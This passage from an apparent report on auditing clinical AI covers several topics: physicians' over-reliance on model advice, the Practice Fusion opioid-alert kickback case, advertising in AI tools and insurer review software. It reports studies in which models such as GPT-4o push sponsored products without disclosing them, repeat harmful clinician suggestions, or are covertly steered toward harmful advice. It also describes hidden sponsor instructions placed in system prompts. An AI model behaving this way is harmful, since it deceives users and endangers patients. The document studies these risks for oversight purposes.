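Physicians who saw the model's advice chose its exact plan in 26.8% of cases, compared with 8.0% among physicians who couldn't see it, and the increase was about as large when the advice was poor. But they also often chose a plan one step away, such as the same drugs with a little less fluid. When the advice was poor, these neighbouring plans were far more likely to be optimal than plans further away, so a physician could often fix the model's mistake with a small adjustment. Adjusting a wrong diagnosis doesn't usually produce the right one,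 which may be why the physicians in Pakistan did worse.

### Citations that make a wrong answer convincing

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) measured how often physicians accept good advice and how often they resist bad advice. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology in 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw answers from a system built on Llama-4 Scout, a model that hospitals can run on their own computers. The system also showed the passages it cited. The physicians rated whether each passage supported the system's answer and could then change their own answers.

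Across 736 decisions, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 of their own wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. They adopted the AI's answer 64.3% of the time when they were wrong and it was right, and kept their own answer 64.6% of the time when they were right and it was wrong.

The second figure varied widely with whether the AI's citations seemed to support its wrong answer. Physicians who started with the right answer kept it in 23 of 25 cases when they thought no citation supported the AI's answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. They also accepted correct advice more often when the citations seemed to support it (76.9% of the time, compared with 34.0% without apparent support).

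A cited passage can discuss the right disease and drug without showing that the answer is correct. Chanda and colleagues argue that such a passage may be more dangerous than no citation, because it makes the answer look verifiable. That is a serious problem for the idea that physicians can check a language model by reading its sources. But the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random, so some questions may have been harder, with wrong answers that physicians would have found plausible whatever the citations contained. The contrast also rests on only 48 decisions, so its size is uncertain even though its direction is clear.

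### What the two rates add up to

These rates make it possible to estimate how well a physician and an AI would do together. Suppose the physician alone is right in 70% of 1,000 cases, the AI alone is right in 85%, and their errors are independent. Both would then be right in 0.70 × 0.85 × 1,000 = 595 cases, and the other combinations can be calculated the same way. Assume also that the physician keeps any answer they agree on and never finds the right answer when both start with a wrong one.

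| Before the physician sees the advice | Cases | Right after she sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 595 | 595 |
| Physician wrong, AI right | 255 | 255 × 0.643 = 164 |
| Physician right, AI wrong | 105 | 105 × 0.646 = 68 |
| Both wrong | 45 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 827 |

The physician and the AI together are right in about 827 cases, compared with 700 for the physician alone and 850 for the AI alone. The advice leads her to correct 164 mistakes and give up 37 right answers. She also rejects correct advice in 91 cases, which is the main reason the pair does worse than the AI. If she adopted correct advice 73.4% of the time instead of 64.3%, and resisted wrong advice as often as before, the pair would be right as often as the AI alone.

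According to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, a meta-analysis of 106 experiments found that having people work with a model improved results when the people were better than the model and worsened them when the model was better.

The 23 extra right answers from the AI alone are not enough reason for the hospital to remove the physician. The table counts every error equally. If the physician tends to catch the dangerous errors and miss those that do little harm, patients may be better off with 827 right answers than with 850. The AI's 85% accuracy is also only an assumption. Suppose the tool is right in only 60% of this hospital's cases, perhaps because its developers trained it on different patients. With the same reliance rates, the physician and AI together would be right in about 717 cases and the AI alone in 600. Much of the value of a physician's review may come from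 protecting patients when a tool is less accurate than its buyers believed.

Assuming that the physician and the AI make errors independently overestimates how well they do together, because questions that are difficult for one tend to be difficult for the other. Chanda and colleagues' counts imply that both began with a wrong answer in 44 of the 736 decisions, whereas independence would have produced about 27. If both were wrong in 90 of the 1,000 cases instead of 45, while their separate accuracy stayed the same, the pair's total would fall from 827 to 814.

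### When the physician sways the AI

Errors overlap even more if the physician tells the AI what she thinks before it answers. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI was far more likely to list a physician's diagnoses if she had already shared them. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) followed this up in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, using simulated conversations about 61 published cases. They tested eight models at different reasoning settings, 21 versions in all. Each version answered alone, then after reading an expert's opinion, and then after reading a plausible opinion that left out the correct diagnosis. Every time, the researchers asked for the model's own analysis.

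The models included the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average when they were given the expert's opinion. Some of that gain probably came from repeating the expert, who had already listed the right answer. The mistaken opinion lowered the rate by an average of 5.4 points, ranging from almost no change for Gemini 3 Pro to a fall of 29.8 points for GPT-4o, the model used in the Pakistani trial.

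The mistaken opinions also proposed harmful next steps, which clinicians had graded by severity. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the steps that could have led to a patient's death, while Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting repeated 11.1%. Newer models have replaced most of those tested, so a hospital would have to repeat the experiment on the version it uses.

Suppose a physician thinks anxiety is causing a patient's breathlessness and mentions this in her question. The AI puts anxiety at the top of its list and recommends reassurance. She appears to have a second opinion that agrees with hers, although the AI might have listed a blood clot in the lung if she had given it only the symptoms. An auditor who later compares her decision with the advice will find that they match. The log therefore has to include her question as well as the AI's answer.

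### Errors that all lean one way

The calculation also counts each answer as either right or wrong, but a tool can lean towards one of several acceptable choices, as the alert that favoured cheap glipizide did. A tool that always leans the same way is harder to catch than one that makes random errors, because its advice looks consistent. If a tool recommends too high a dose on Monday and too low a dose for a similar patient on Tuesday, the contradiction gives the physician a reason to distrust it.

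Suppose two drugs are each the better choice for half of the patients with some condition, and a tool recommends the more expensive one for 70% of them. A physician who sees 20 recommendations will find the expensive drug in about 14, instead of the expected 10. Chance alone would produce 14 or more about 6% of the time, so she has little reason to be suspicious. A pharmacist who counts 1,000 recommendations will find the expensive drug in about 700 instead of 500, a difference too large to be explained by chance.

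Physicians may miss a consistent error even when they see the outcomes. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked 105 physicians to treat 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, since 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. Physicians learned each patient's outcome immediately after deciding whether to treat.

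The physicians gave the drug to 89.3% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 55.7% of the others. Afterwards, they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, although the correct rating was 50 for both.

Part of the explanation is that the physicians' own decisions made the labels look accurate. At those treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 patients labelled highly sensitive would recover, compared with 14 of the 30 others, only because more of them received the drug. To detect the error, a physician would have had to compare the two groups separately for treated and untreated patients. The first group had so few untreated patients that even a careful physician had little evidence to use.

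In a second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Physicians still gave it to 78.3% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and rated its effectiveness for them at 67.6, when the correct answer was zero. In the first experiment, which also surveyed attitudes to AI, physicians' attitudes made no significant difference to how often they gave the drug to either group. A hospital therefore can't assume that physicians who are sceptical of AI will catch this kind of error.

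The tasks were very artificial. The physicians knew only each patient's label and outcome, and nobody told them whether the AI had been validated. In normal practice, it is sensible to keep using a tested classification despite a few surprising patients. The researchers had found the same pattern among members of the public in an earlier study, so the problem does not seem limited to physicians.

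Deliberate steering may be just as hard to notice. Hudes's *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?* describes a 2026 preprint, not yet peer-reviewed, in which 225 physicians worked through written neurocritical care cases with AI advice. When someone had steered the advice towards a harmful choice, 49.4% of the physicians' targeted decisions were harmful, compared with 2.0% when the advice was properly aligned. Only two of the 225 physicians detected the manipulation.

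About half of the targeted decisions were therefore not harmful, yet almost nobody realised something was wrong with the tool. A physician who rejects one bad recommendation will usually treat it as an isolated mistake. Unless somebody collects and compares the rejections, the next physician receives the same advice.

### Alerts dismissed by habit

Physicians in written experiments often accept too much of the advice they are given, while those who work with live alerts often dismiss almost all of them. Part of the reason may be that a physician usually asks a language model for help because she is unsure, whereas an alert interrupts her after she has made up her mind. She may also have seen the same alert 50 times before for patients who were in no danger.

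The high override rates for kidney alerts show how common this is. The number of alerts is part of the problem. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system* (Ancker et al., 2017) found that primary care clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one in the same visit. This loss of attention is usually called *alert fatigue*.

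Suppose five of every 100 alerts warrant a change to the prescription. A careful physician accepts those five and overrides the other 95. A careless colleague also accepts five, but she picks them without reading and will usually miss all five that warrant a change. Both have an override rate of 95%, so a reviewer can't use that rate to tell them apart.

Counting appropriate overrides hardly distinguishes the two physicians either. All 95 of the careful physician's overrides were appropriate, but so were about 90 of her colleague's, because most of the alerts were useless. The share of appropriate overrides depends on the quality of the alerts as well as the physician's care, which may help explain why it varied so widely between studies of kidney alerts. A more useful measure is the share of important alerts that each physician acted on, which is five out of five for the careful physician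 and probably none for her colleague. To calculate it, the auditor has to review the alerts that physicians accepted as well as those they overrode.

Someone then has to decide which alerts were important. For the metformin alert, the hospital could agree in advance that an override is appropriate if a newer blood test was normal, if the physician had already lowered the dose, or if a kidney specialist had approved the drug. Two pharmacists can then independently apply those criteria to each chart, without seeing the physician's name or the patient's outcome. A reviewer who knows that a patient was harmed will tend to judge the override more harshly. If the pharmacists often disagree, the criteria need revising.

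Judgements about whether an override was appropriate are associated with harm. Wong and colleagues (2018), in *Prospective evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support over-rides in the intensive care unit*, judged about 82% of overrides appropriate. Actual and potential drug injuries were roughly six times as frequent after inappropriate overrides as after appropriate ones.

The software's logs can help an auditor choose which charts to read. A physician who closes every alert within a second has not read them. The same is probably true of one who types only a full stop as the reason each time, or who overrides warnings of a fatal interaction as often as reminders about duplicate vitamins. But a quick override may be reasonable if the physician dealt with the same alert for the same patient the day before. The hospital should then change the alert so that it doesn't appear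 again.

### Loss of skill

A physician can catch a tool's mistakes only if she could have made the decision reasonably well without it, and regular use may weaken that ability. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI to point out growths during bowel examinations. It compared examinations that physicians performed without the AI before and after its introduction. The share in which the physician found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

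This was an observational study of 19 experienced physicians, and something else may have changed at the same time, such as the mix of patients or the physicians' workload. It also tested a visual skill, and physicians might lose the ability to diagnose from a patient's history at a different rate, or not at all.

If such a loss lowered the physician's own accuracy from 70% to 60% and everything else in the earlier calculation stayed the same, the pair's total would fall from 827 right answers to 787. The actual drop might be larger, since a less skilled physician would probably also find it harder to resist wrong advice. A hospital that has physicians answer first in a random sample of cases can also use those answers to check whether their unaided accuracy is falling.

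### Remedies that researchers have tested

Training is not enough on its own to ensure that physicians catch wrong advice, since the 44 physicians in Pakistan had already had 20 hours of it. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it can't show whether the course helped.

The same group then tried giving physicians a warning. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) recruited 72 physicians with AI training for the trial in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They again used six written cases, three with deliberate errors, but the advice now came from ChatGPT-5.1. Some physicians saw only the advice. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a score and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. The score was the average of ratings from three language models from different families.

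The group with the warnings scored 7.6 points higher, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. The result is encouraging, especially as the display adds little work. But physicians saw the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so their separate effects are unknown. The traffic light may also work less well on natural errors than on planted ones. If all the models learned the same mistake from similar training text, the mistake will get a green light, which will make it more convincing.

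Making the advice less directive, so that physicians have to think for themselves, did not help when Sivaraman and colleagues tested it. They showed some physicians two or three options to consider and others a list of options to avoid. Physicians chose an optimal plan 47.9% of the time with options to consider and 42.9% with options to avoid, compared with 56.3% with a single recommendation. Only the difference between the single recommendation and the options to avoid was statistically significant. Some physicians found conflicting options confusing, and 23 commented that they would rather see what to do than what not to do. Changing when the advice appears might help, since physicians deferred more to advice they saw first in research described in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

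Other remedies change the AI's behaviour. Lopez and colleagues ran each conversation 20 times and kept only the recommendations that appeared in more than half of the runs. This reduced the repetition of potentially fatal suggestions from 32.1% to 5.3%. They also told three models that the clinician was uncertain, which helped the models recover accuracy lost to mistaken opinions without losing the benefit of expert ones. A majority vote filters out errors that appear in only a minority of runs, but it would not remove a consistent bias.

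Chanda and colleagues suggest that software could show whether a source proves an answer or merely covers the same subject, and warn physicians when its search found little evidence. They also suggest an explicit check before a physician changes her answer. They did not test these ideas, and the extra check would make it harder to accept good advice as well as bad.

### From written cases to the bedside

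Written cases leave out much of what makes review difficult. The author has already selected the relevant facts, and nobody interrupts the physician to ask about another patient. But a physician at the bedside can examine the patient again, call a colleague or wait a day to see what happens. She also has more reason to be careful, because a real person may be hurt.

The experiments also had an unrealistically high number of errors. In the Pakistani trial, half of the recommendations given to one group were wrong, as were 12 of the last 40 in the mammogram experiment. If a real tool is wrong in one case in 50, physicians may stop looking for mistakes and do worse than in the experiments. But frequent errors may also confuse people who would have recognised an occasional one. The experiments are therefore good evidence that wrong advice can mislead trained physicians, but a poor guide to how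 often it will do so in a particular clinic.

Some evidence comes from practice. Physicians did little to correct the care management scores that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, although administrative rules also played a part. The override studies also examined real prescribing, but they mostly concern simple alerts, and their findings may not apply to a language model's treatment plan.

A hospital can make its own test more realistic by using mistakes its tool has actually made. It can collect them by running the tool in *silent mode*, on live patients but without showing its advice to clinicians. It can then turn those cases into exercises and mix them with others in which the advice was right. The physicians could question an actor or a simulated patient instead of reading a summary. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, for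 example, physicians interviewed virtual patients by voice, and researchers measured how often the physicians' diagnoses matched incorrect suggestions from the AI.

The hospital should not plant wrong advice in the records of real patients, because a physician might follow it before anyone could step in. The exercise also needs to include enough wrong recommendations to give a useful result. Ten physicians who each see three would provide 30 decisions. If they resisted the wrong advice in 65% of them, the true rate could easily be 17 points higher or lower. Thirty decisions are enough to reveal a serious problem, but too few to rank the physicians or to show that a small change to the screen has helped.

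## Checking for drug company money

Exercises with planted mistakes show whether physicians notice advice that is wrong for one patient. They do little to reveal when a drug company has paid to have its products suggested slightly more often, because each suggestion may be acceptable on its own. The clearest record of such a deal comes from the criminal case against Practice Fusion, the first against a US vendor of health records software.

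### How an opioid maker bought an alert

Practice Fusion gave physicians its software for free and earned part of its revenue from drug companies, which paid it to build alerts. The Department of Justice's *Information* (2020), which sets out the criminal charges, identifies the company that paid for the pain alert only as "Pharma Co. X". The department's later announcement, *Former Practice Fusion Sales Executive Pleads Guilty To Obstructing Government Investigations*, names it as Purdue Pharma, the seller of OxyContin. Practice Fusion admitted most of what follows in the department's *Statement of Facts* (2020).

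Purdue sold extended-release opioids, which act over many hours and carry a higher risk of overdose and death than immediate-release ones. By early 2015, the average dose of its leading product was falling as physicians became more cautious. Purdue and Practice Fusion had earlier discussed a tool to screen patients for the risk of opioid abuse but did not pursue it. Practice Fusion instead proposed an alert based on the "brand objectives" of three Purdue drugs. Those objectives included reaching patients who had never taken opioids and those taking immediate-release ones.

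A Practice Fusion employee estimated that the alert would bring Purdue 2,777 patients and between $8.5 million and $11.3 million in revenue. Staff kept such figures out of the written proposal and planned to go through them with Purdue in person. One executive wrote that the goal was "to sell it as a study". Purdue itself forecast that 22,500 patients would switch to extended-release opioids and that the company would get back twice what it spent. It later lowered the expected return to 1.31 times its spending.

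Purdue paid $959,700, of which $815,100 was for the alert and $144,600 for an analysis of past records. The money came in equal shares from the marketing budgets of its three opioid brands. The software displayed the alert more than 230 million times, so Purdue paid less than half a cent per display.

Under the contract, the project was to follow national guidelines and not encourage the use of any product specific to Purdue. But in its notes from the first design call, Practice Fusion defined success as more prescriptions for Purdue's drugs. The alert did not have to name those drugs. Purdue had said that it held 83% of the market for branded extended-release opioids, so it could expect to profit from anything that promoted the whole class.

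### What the marketing department changed

Purdue's director of electronic marketing was not a physician and had no expertise in treating pain. Yet according to the Department of Justice, the director helped define chronic pain for the alert and chose a pain questionnaire with the marketing team, and the clinical logic needed the director's approval. In January 2016, the director asked for a checkbox for physicians to record that they had started an extended-release opioid, hoping it would make them reconsider the treatment at follow-up. Purdue's head of marketing wanted to see a mock-up before approving the project, so Practice Fusion added extended-release opioids to the draft as a treatment option.

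Physicians at both companies also approved the design. One of them, at Purdue, had listed concerns, including that the questionnaire could increase opioid use and that the programme must not look as if it was changing prescriptions.

The finished product had three parts. The first prompted the physician to record a pain score from 0 to 10. The second suggested the questionnaire if the patient had scored 4 or more at least twice in three months or had a diagnosis of chronic pain. The questionnaire covers how bad the pain is and how it affects the patient's life. The third prompted the physician for a treatment plan and offered a menu of ten entries in alphabetical order. Opioid therapy was seventh, with "short-acting, long-acting/extended release" in brackets.

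The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published a guideline on opioids for chronic pain in March 2016, four months before the alert launched. People working on the alert at both companies read the guideline but did not use its recommendations.

| CDC guideline | The alert |
|---|---|
| Prefer treatments other than opioids for chronic pain | Listed opioids on an equal footing with the other treatments |
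| Start with immediate-release opioids | Offered both kinds together, even for patients who had never taken an opioid |
| Keep extended-release opioids for severe, continuous pain, after at least a week of daily immediate-release opioids | Could offer them after two scores of 4 out of 10, even if these came from separate short-lived problems |

The companies took most of the menu from a medical journal article on preventing opioid abuse. The article warned that it was not meant as instruction in treating chronic pain. Purdue asked to add opioids to the article's list of treatments. The companies left out the article's precautions, such as screening patients for addiction.

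### How many prescriptions it caused

The alert ran from July 2016 until spring 2019. Physicians wrote hundreds of thousands of prescriptions for extended-release opioids after seeing it, but they would have written many of these anyway. The Department of Justice attributes tens of thousands of additional prescriptions to the alert, because providers who received it prescribed these drugs at a higher rate than those who did not.

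Practice Fusion admitted the difference in rates, but its Department of Justice statement doesn't estimate the number of extra prescriptions. Physicians who saw the alert may already have had more patients in pain, and neither document explains how the comparison accounted for that. The estimate is therefore uncertain, although it is consistent with Practice Fusion's own analysis. In December 2016, the company told Purdue that prescribing had shifted from immediate-release to extended-release opioids since the alert's launch, most of all in emergency medicine, orthopaedics and pain medicine.

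In the same presentation, only 39% of patients on extended-release opioids had less pain afterwards, the lowest share for any treatment compared. This is weak evidence about the drugs, since patients with the most stubborn pain may be the most likely to receive them. But the result gave neither company a medical reason to keep promoting them. A Purdue lawyer at the meeting considered pausing the alert because it had not had a proper legal review. Practice Fusion then supplied review documents that did not disclose the commercial aim, and the alert stayed on for more than two years.

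The companies also presented a poster at a public symposium, reporting that the share of care plans that included opioid therapy had fallen from 33.1% to 20.2%. But the alert had led physicians to record thousands more plans each month, so the number of plans with opioids could still have risen. If physicians had recorded 10,000 plans before and 20,000 after (invented figures), the number with opioids would have risen from 3,310 to 4,040. The poster included no analysis of actual opioid prescriptions.

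### Why physicians could not see it

If the alert caused 50,000 extra prescriptions, that would be one for every 4,600 times it appeared. The alert had reached 97,000 providers by the end of November 2016. Even if no others saw it, the extra prescriptions would average about one for every two providers over nearly three years, too few for any provider to notice in her own work.

Each step was also reasonable. A physician measured a patient's pain, asked how it affected him and chose a treatment from a list that included physical therapy. She could have compared the list with the CDC guideline and found that the list fell short. But she might equally have seen it as a convenient way to document her plan. The software presented the alert as objective medical guidance, and the evidence of commercial influence was in records she never saw.

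| Record | What it would have shown | Who had it |
|---|---|---|
| The alert's triggers and menu, next to the CDC guideline | The alert ignored the main recommendations | Anyone using the software |
| Prescriptions by physicians with and without the alert | More extended-release opioids among those who received it | Practice Fusion |
| Purdue's budget | Three opioid brands paid from marketing funds | Purdue |
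| Sales forecasts | Both companies judged the price by the expected rise in prescriptions | Both companies |
| Design emails | Marketers chose the questionnaire and asked for changes to the menu | Both companies |

An auditor who asked only for the contract would have learned that Purdue was paying, but would also have seen a promise to follow guidelines. The sales forecasts are much more revealing, because a company that only wants to improve care has no need to predict prescriptions. The forecasts may be in a spreadsheet or an email, since staff who know that lawyers read the slides will keep the figures out of them.

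Vendor employees can also delete records. According to the Department of Justice, a former Practice Fusion sales executive pleaded guilty to attempting to obstruct the investigation and admitted deleting hundreds of relevant files from his work laptop. A hospital should secure the right to inspect sponsorship records in its vendor contract before any dispute arises, though a small practice using free software is unlikely to obtain that right.

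### When a paid recommendation is a crime

The Anti-Kickback Statute prohibits knowingly and willfully taking payment for recommending, or arranging for, the order of a product that a federal health programme pays for. An auditor of clinical decision support therefore has to ask who paid the vendor, what they expected in return, and whether Medicare or another federal programme covers the product.

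The charges describe higher opioid sales as "a purpose" of the payment, which does not rule out other, better purposes for the alert. They do not identify a patient harmed by the alert. Practice Fusion admitted knowing that it could not lawfully sell alerts based on a drug company's expected return, and that any alert had to be consistent with medical guidelines and federal quality measures.

Practice Fusion agreed in January 2020 to pay $145 million. The Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million to Resolve Criminal and Civil Investigations* lists a criminal fine of about $25.4 million, forfeiture of nearly $1 million and about $118.6 million in civil settlements with the federal government and the states. The civil settlements covered both the kickbacks and allegations that the company had obtained federal certification for its software by deception.

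The federal civil settlement also covered thirteen other sponsored alerts. The government alleged that drug companies helped choose the guidelines behind the alerts and set the criteria for showing them, and sometimes drafted the wording. Practice Fusion did not admit these claims as part of the criminal case, and no court has ruled on them.

Prosecutors deferred the criminal case against Practice Fusion on condition that it cooperated, published the underlying documents and accepted an independent overseer. According to its parent company, Veradigm (2020), the overseer's term was three years. Practice Fusion could still run sponsored alerts, but the overseer had to approve each one first. In 2022, prosecutors and the company settled a dispute over whether it was complying. The Department of Justice's *United States and Practice Fusion, Inc. Resolve Allegations* reports a further fine of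 $200,000 and an eleven-week extension, and that Practice Fusion denied any failure to comply. Purdue pleaded guilty in November 2020 to its part in the conspiracy.

Allowing sponsored alerts under supervision is defensible, because a reminder about an overdue vaccine may help patients even if the manufacturer pays for it. But the vaccine still has to be one that independent experts would recommend, and physicians should know who paid.

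### Free AI tools and their advertisers

OpenEvidence, the question-answering service for clinicians, resembles Practice Fusion in that clinicians use it for free and it earns money from advertising, including drug company advertising. That does not mean that anyone pays for its answers. An internal Practice Fusion email from 2014 made the relevant distinction between sponsoring clinical decisions, which had "legal implications", and displaying a banner that might influence prescribing.

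A banner is still very valuable to a drug company if a physician sees it just before choosing a treatment. Purdue's marketers liked the pain alert partly because it put them, in effect, in the examination room. A physician who asks an AI tool about a patient's diabetes drugs is at a similar point in her decision.

Nina Singh and Michelle Mello discussed this problem in JAMA in June 2026. Populer's *AI-Powered CDS in Medicine Navigating Advertising Challenges and Ethical Standards* summarises their article. According to that summary, they are concerned that physicians see advertisements frequently, and that the advertisements appear next to answers to related clinical questions. They want advertisements to be clearly separated from answers and transparently labelled, with strict limits on targeting them by the physician's question and continuing oversight by health systems and professional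 organisations.

The limit on targeting is probably the most important of these and the most expensive for the vendor. Even when a drug advertisement is labelled as paid, it can influence a physician who sees it while choosing a drug for diabetes. Under a strict limit, she might see the same diabetes advertisement while reading about a broken wrist, when it is less likely to affect a prescription. The advertiser would also pay the vendor less for it.

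EBSCO's *Are Physicians Easy Prey* objects to advertising alongside material that earns physicians continuing education credit. It mentions a proposal published in JAMA two decades ago to stop drug companies from directly financing such education, and argues that medicine had largely abandoned these practices. EBSCO sells a competing product by subscription, so it has a commercial reason to criticise free tools, but its point about education is still valid.

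Singh and Mello also recognise that advertising lets clinicians use a tool when their institutions don't pay for a subscription. Without it, a physician in a small rural practice may rely on an old textbook or a general chatbot, and her patients could be worse off. Subscriptions can also create commercial pressure, since a vendor may want to please the hospitals or insurers that pay it. An advertisement for an SGLT2 inhibitor might even help the 78-year-old woman with weak kidneys, by reminding her physician of a drug that the clinic's price-ranked alert had left out. But the manufacturer would pay for the advertisement whether or not the drug suited her, so the physician would need to check it against an answer that the manufacturer had not influenced.

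### Three ways for money to reach an answer

An advertisement beside an answer doesn't change the answer itself. OpenAI began testing advertisements of this kind in ChatGPT in February 2026. *Advertising and large language models* (Crossman, Weng and colleagues, 2026) reports the company's assurances that it labels the advertisements, keeps them separate from the main answer and does not let them influence what the model writes. Users can check the label and position, but the last promise is harder to check, whichever company makes it, because users can't see the instructions and data involved.

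A vendor could also promote a sponsor's drug through the system prompt, which is the set of instructions given to the model. The prompt might name a "partner" drug or tell the model to mention it where relevant. The physician would then see an ordinary-looking answer with no advertisement. A hospital can ask the vendor for the full system prompt and a written statement that no sponsor appears in it. If the vendor offers an account without advertisements, the hospital can also ask the same questions there and compare how often each company's drugs come first.

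The third route is the material that the model learns from or retrieves. Crossman and colleagues warn that a well-funded organisation could flood the internet with favourable articles and reviews, which a model might then repeat in what looks like a neutral summary. Their article is a commentary and does not show that this has happened with a drug. Restricting a tool to medical journals would keep out most such material, but drug companies fund many of the trials that journals publish. An auditor looking for this problem has to check which sources the tool cites and who paid for them. The vendor may not know about the problem, and removing every advertisement from the product would not fix it.

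### Experiments with sponsored answers

Researchers have tested sponsorship in a model's instructions, but mostly outside medicine. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated a study by Wu and colleagues, which found that most of 23 models would recommend a sponsored flight at about twice the price of the alternative. The repeat used ten models that anyone can download and two older OpenAI models. The system prompt made each model a travel assistant on a site with three sponsoring airlines. A customer then asked for help choosing between two flights on similar schedules, a sponsored one for $1,200 to $1,500 and another for $500 to $700.

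The ten downloadable models recommended the expensive flight 46.9% of the time on average, but the rate was 17% for Phi-4-mini-instruct and 81% for Qwen3.5-9B. GPT-4o recommended it 45% of the time. When the customer had asked to book the cheaper flight, GPT-4o still brought up the sponsored one in 79% of trials, and it did not clearly disclose the sponsorship in 71% of those.

Other tests included a prompt to promote the sponsors. GPT-4o promoted a study website to a student with a maths problem only 4% of the time, but it promoted payday lenders to a customer in financial distress in all 100 trials. A hospital therefore can't assume that a tool's results for one kind of product will hold for others.

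For flights, the remedy that worked best was having the customer first ask for a neutral comparison table. Recommendations of the sponsored flight then fell to 1.0% among the ten models and to zero for the two from OpenAI. A physician could likewise ask for a table of the reasonable drugs, with the evidence, kidney limits and price of each, before asking which one to use. This may not work as well in medicine, because two flights on similar schedules differ mainly in price, while drugs differ in many ways that a biased table could leave out. Asking for a table would also do nothing about biased sources.

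The researchers used another language model to grade the answers, and at first gave it too little room to finish its reasoning. It returned blank grades, so sponsored recommendations seemed to appear in only 4.7% of trials. An auditor who relied on that figure would have cleared the models. Reading a few dozen answers by hand would probably have exposed the error.

The evidence on health is sparse and less alarming. The review *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* identified two studies of commercial influence on health information for consumers, and neither demonstrated systematic steering. The same review cites a study of programming in which models favoured particular providers and sometimes silently replaced a service the user had specified. This shows that models can favour some companies' products, but not how much this would affect prescriptions. Whether physicians would notice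 is a greater concern, since almost none did in the neurocritical care experiment.

None of these experiments measured whether an advertisement in an AI tool led to an actual prescription. The Practice Fusion case involved prescriptions, but a paid alert inside a patient's record is a stronger intervention than a banner beside an answer. The evidence so far does not establish that advertising in a tool such as OpenEvidence changes what patients receive.

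The companies involved are better able to find out. A vendor knows which physicians saw which advertisement. It could show an advertisement to a random half of its physicians and use pharmacy data to compare what the two groups prescribe. Advertisers have good reason to ask for this comparison. Purdue's marketers asked about the commercial effect of the pain alert within about three months of its launch. A hospital considering an advertising-funded tool should ask to see any report on prescribing that the vendor has given to an advertiser.

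## Checking tools that decide what an insurer pays for

A drug company gains when physicians prescribe more, while an insurer usually gains when it pays for less care. Many US insurers use software to help judge requests for prior authorization, and some also use it on bills for care that patients have already received. The physician who reviews the software's advice works for the insurer or for a company it has hired, and has usually never met the patient. She decides only whether the insurer will pay, but if the patient can't afford the treatment otherwise, her decision also determines whether he gets it.

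### From request to appeal

Suppose a physician wants to treat a 70-year-old man's back pain with an epidural steroid injection, which delivers an anti-inflammatory drug close to the spinal nerves. Her clinic sends the insurer the procedure and diagnosis codes, along with his records. Software confirms his coverage and compares the records with the insurer's criteria, which might require three months of pain and an unsuccessful course of physiotherapy. If everything matches, the software may approve the request at once. If not, a nurse or physician reviews it, and a physician signs any refusal. After a refusal, the clinic can send more records, ask to speak to the reviewer or appeal.

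An insurer can raise the number of refusals at any of these steps while leaving its published criteria alone.

| Step | What the insurer can adjust | Change that leads to more refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The documents it asks for | Refuse if any form is missing |
| Matching | How the software reads the criteria | Count physiotherapy only if the notes give dates |
| Automatic approval | The score a request needs | Raise it, so that more requests go to reviewers |
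| Physician sign-off | Time per case and what the screen shows | Allow less time and show a suggested refusal first |
| Appeal | The effort it takes | Require a new letter and a fax |

The score for automatic approval is a threshold like the ones in clinical models, and moving it can greatly change the number of refusals. In an invented example, the software approves 700 of 1,000 requests, and reviewers refuse 60 of the other 300. The insurer then raises the score so that the software approves only 400. The 300 extra requests that now reach reviewers are stronger than the first 300, so reviewers refuse only 24 of them. Total refusals still rise by 40%, from 60 to 84, and a physician has signed every one. Some of those 24 requests may have been wrongly approved under the old setting, so an auditor has to read them before criticising the change.

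### Three disputed tools

EviCore, a company owned by the insurer Cigna, reviews coverage requests for many US insurers. In October 2024, ProPublica and the Capitol Forum reported that EviCore's software scored each request by how likely reviewers were to approve it, and approved high-scoring requests automatically. Insiders called the cut-off "the dial" and said that EviCore could adjust it to send more requests to reviewers, which led to more refusals. The reporters also found that EviCore told insurers to expect to save $3 on medical care for every $1 they paid it. EviCore replied that it follows evidence-based guidelines and protects patients from unnecessary care. The reporters relied on documents and interviews, and did not establish how many patients lost care they needed because of changes to the cut-off.

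Cigna's PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", checked bills for certain tests and treatments after patients had received them. If the diagnosis on the bill was not on Cigna's list for that procedure, the software passed the bill to a physician to refuse. The same two news organisations reported in March 2023 that Cigna's physicians had refused more than 300,000 payment requests this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

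According to a former Cigna physician, the average is so low because physicians signed refusals in batches. Cigna replied that PxDx was a simple sorting tool, not AI, that it sped up payment, and that it could not deny anyone care because patients had already received it. The distinction between refusing care and refusing payment is fair, but a patient can still be billed for a refused test. A mismatch can also mean the clinic left out a diagnosis, which a reviewer could discover only by opening the chart. Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in 2023. In March 2025, the judge dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed, without deciding whether they were true.

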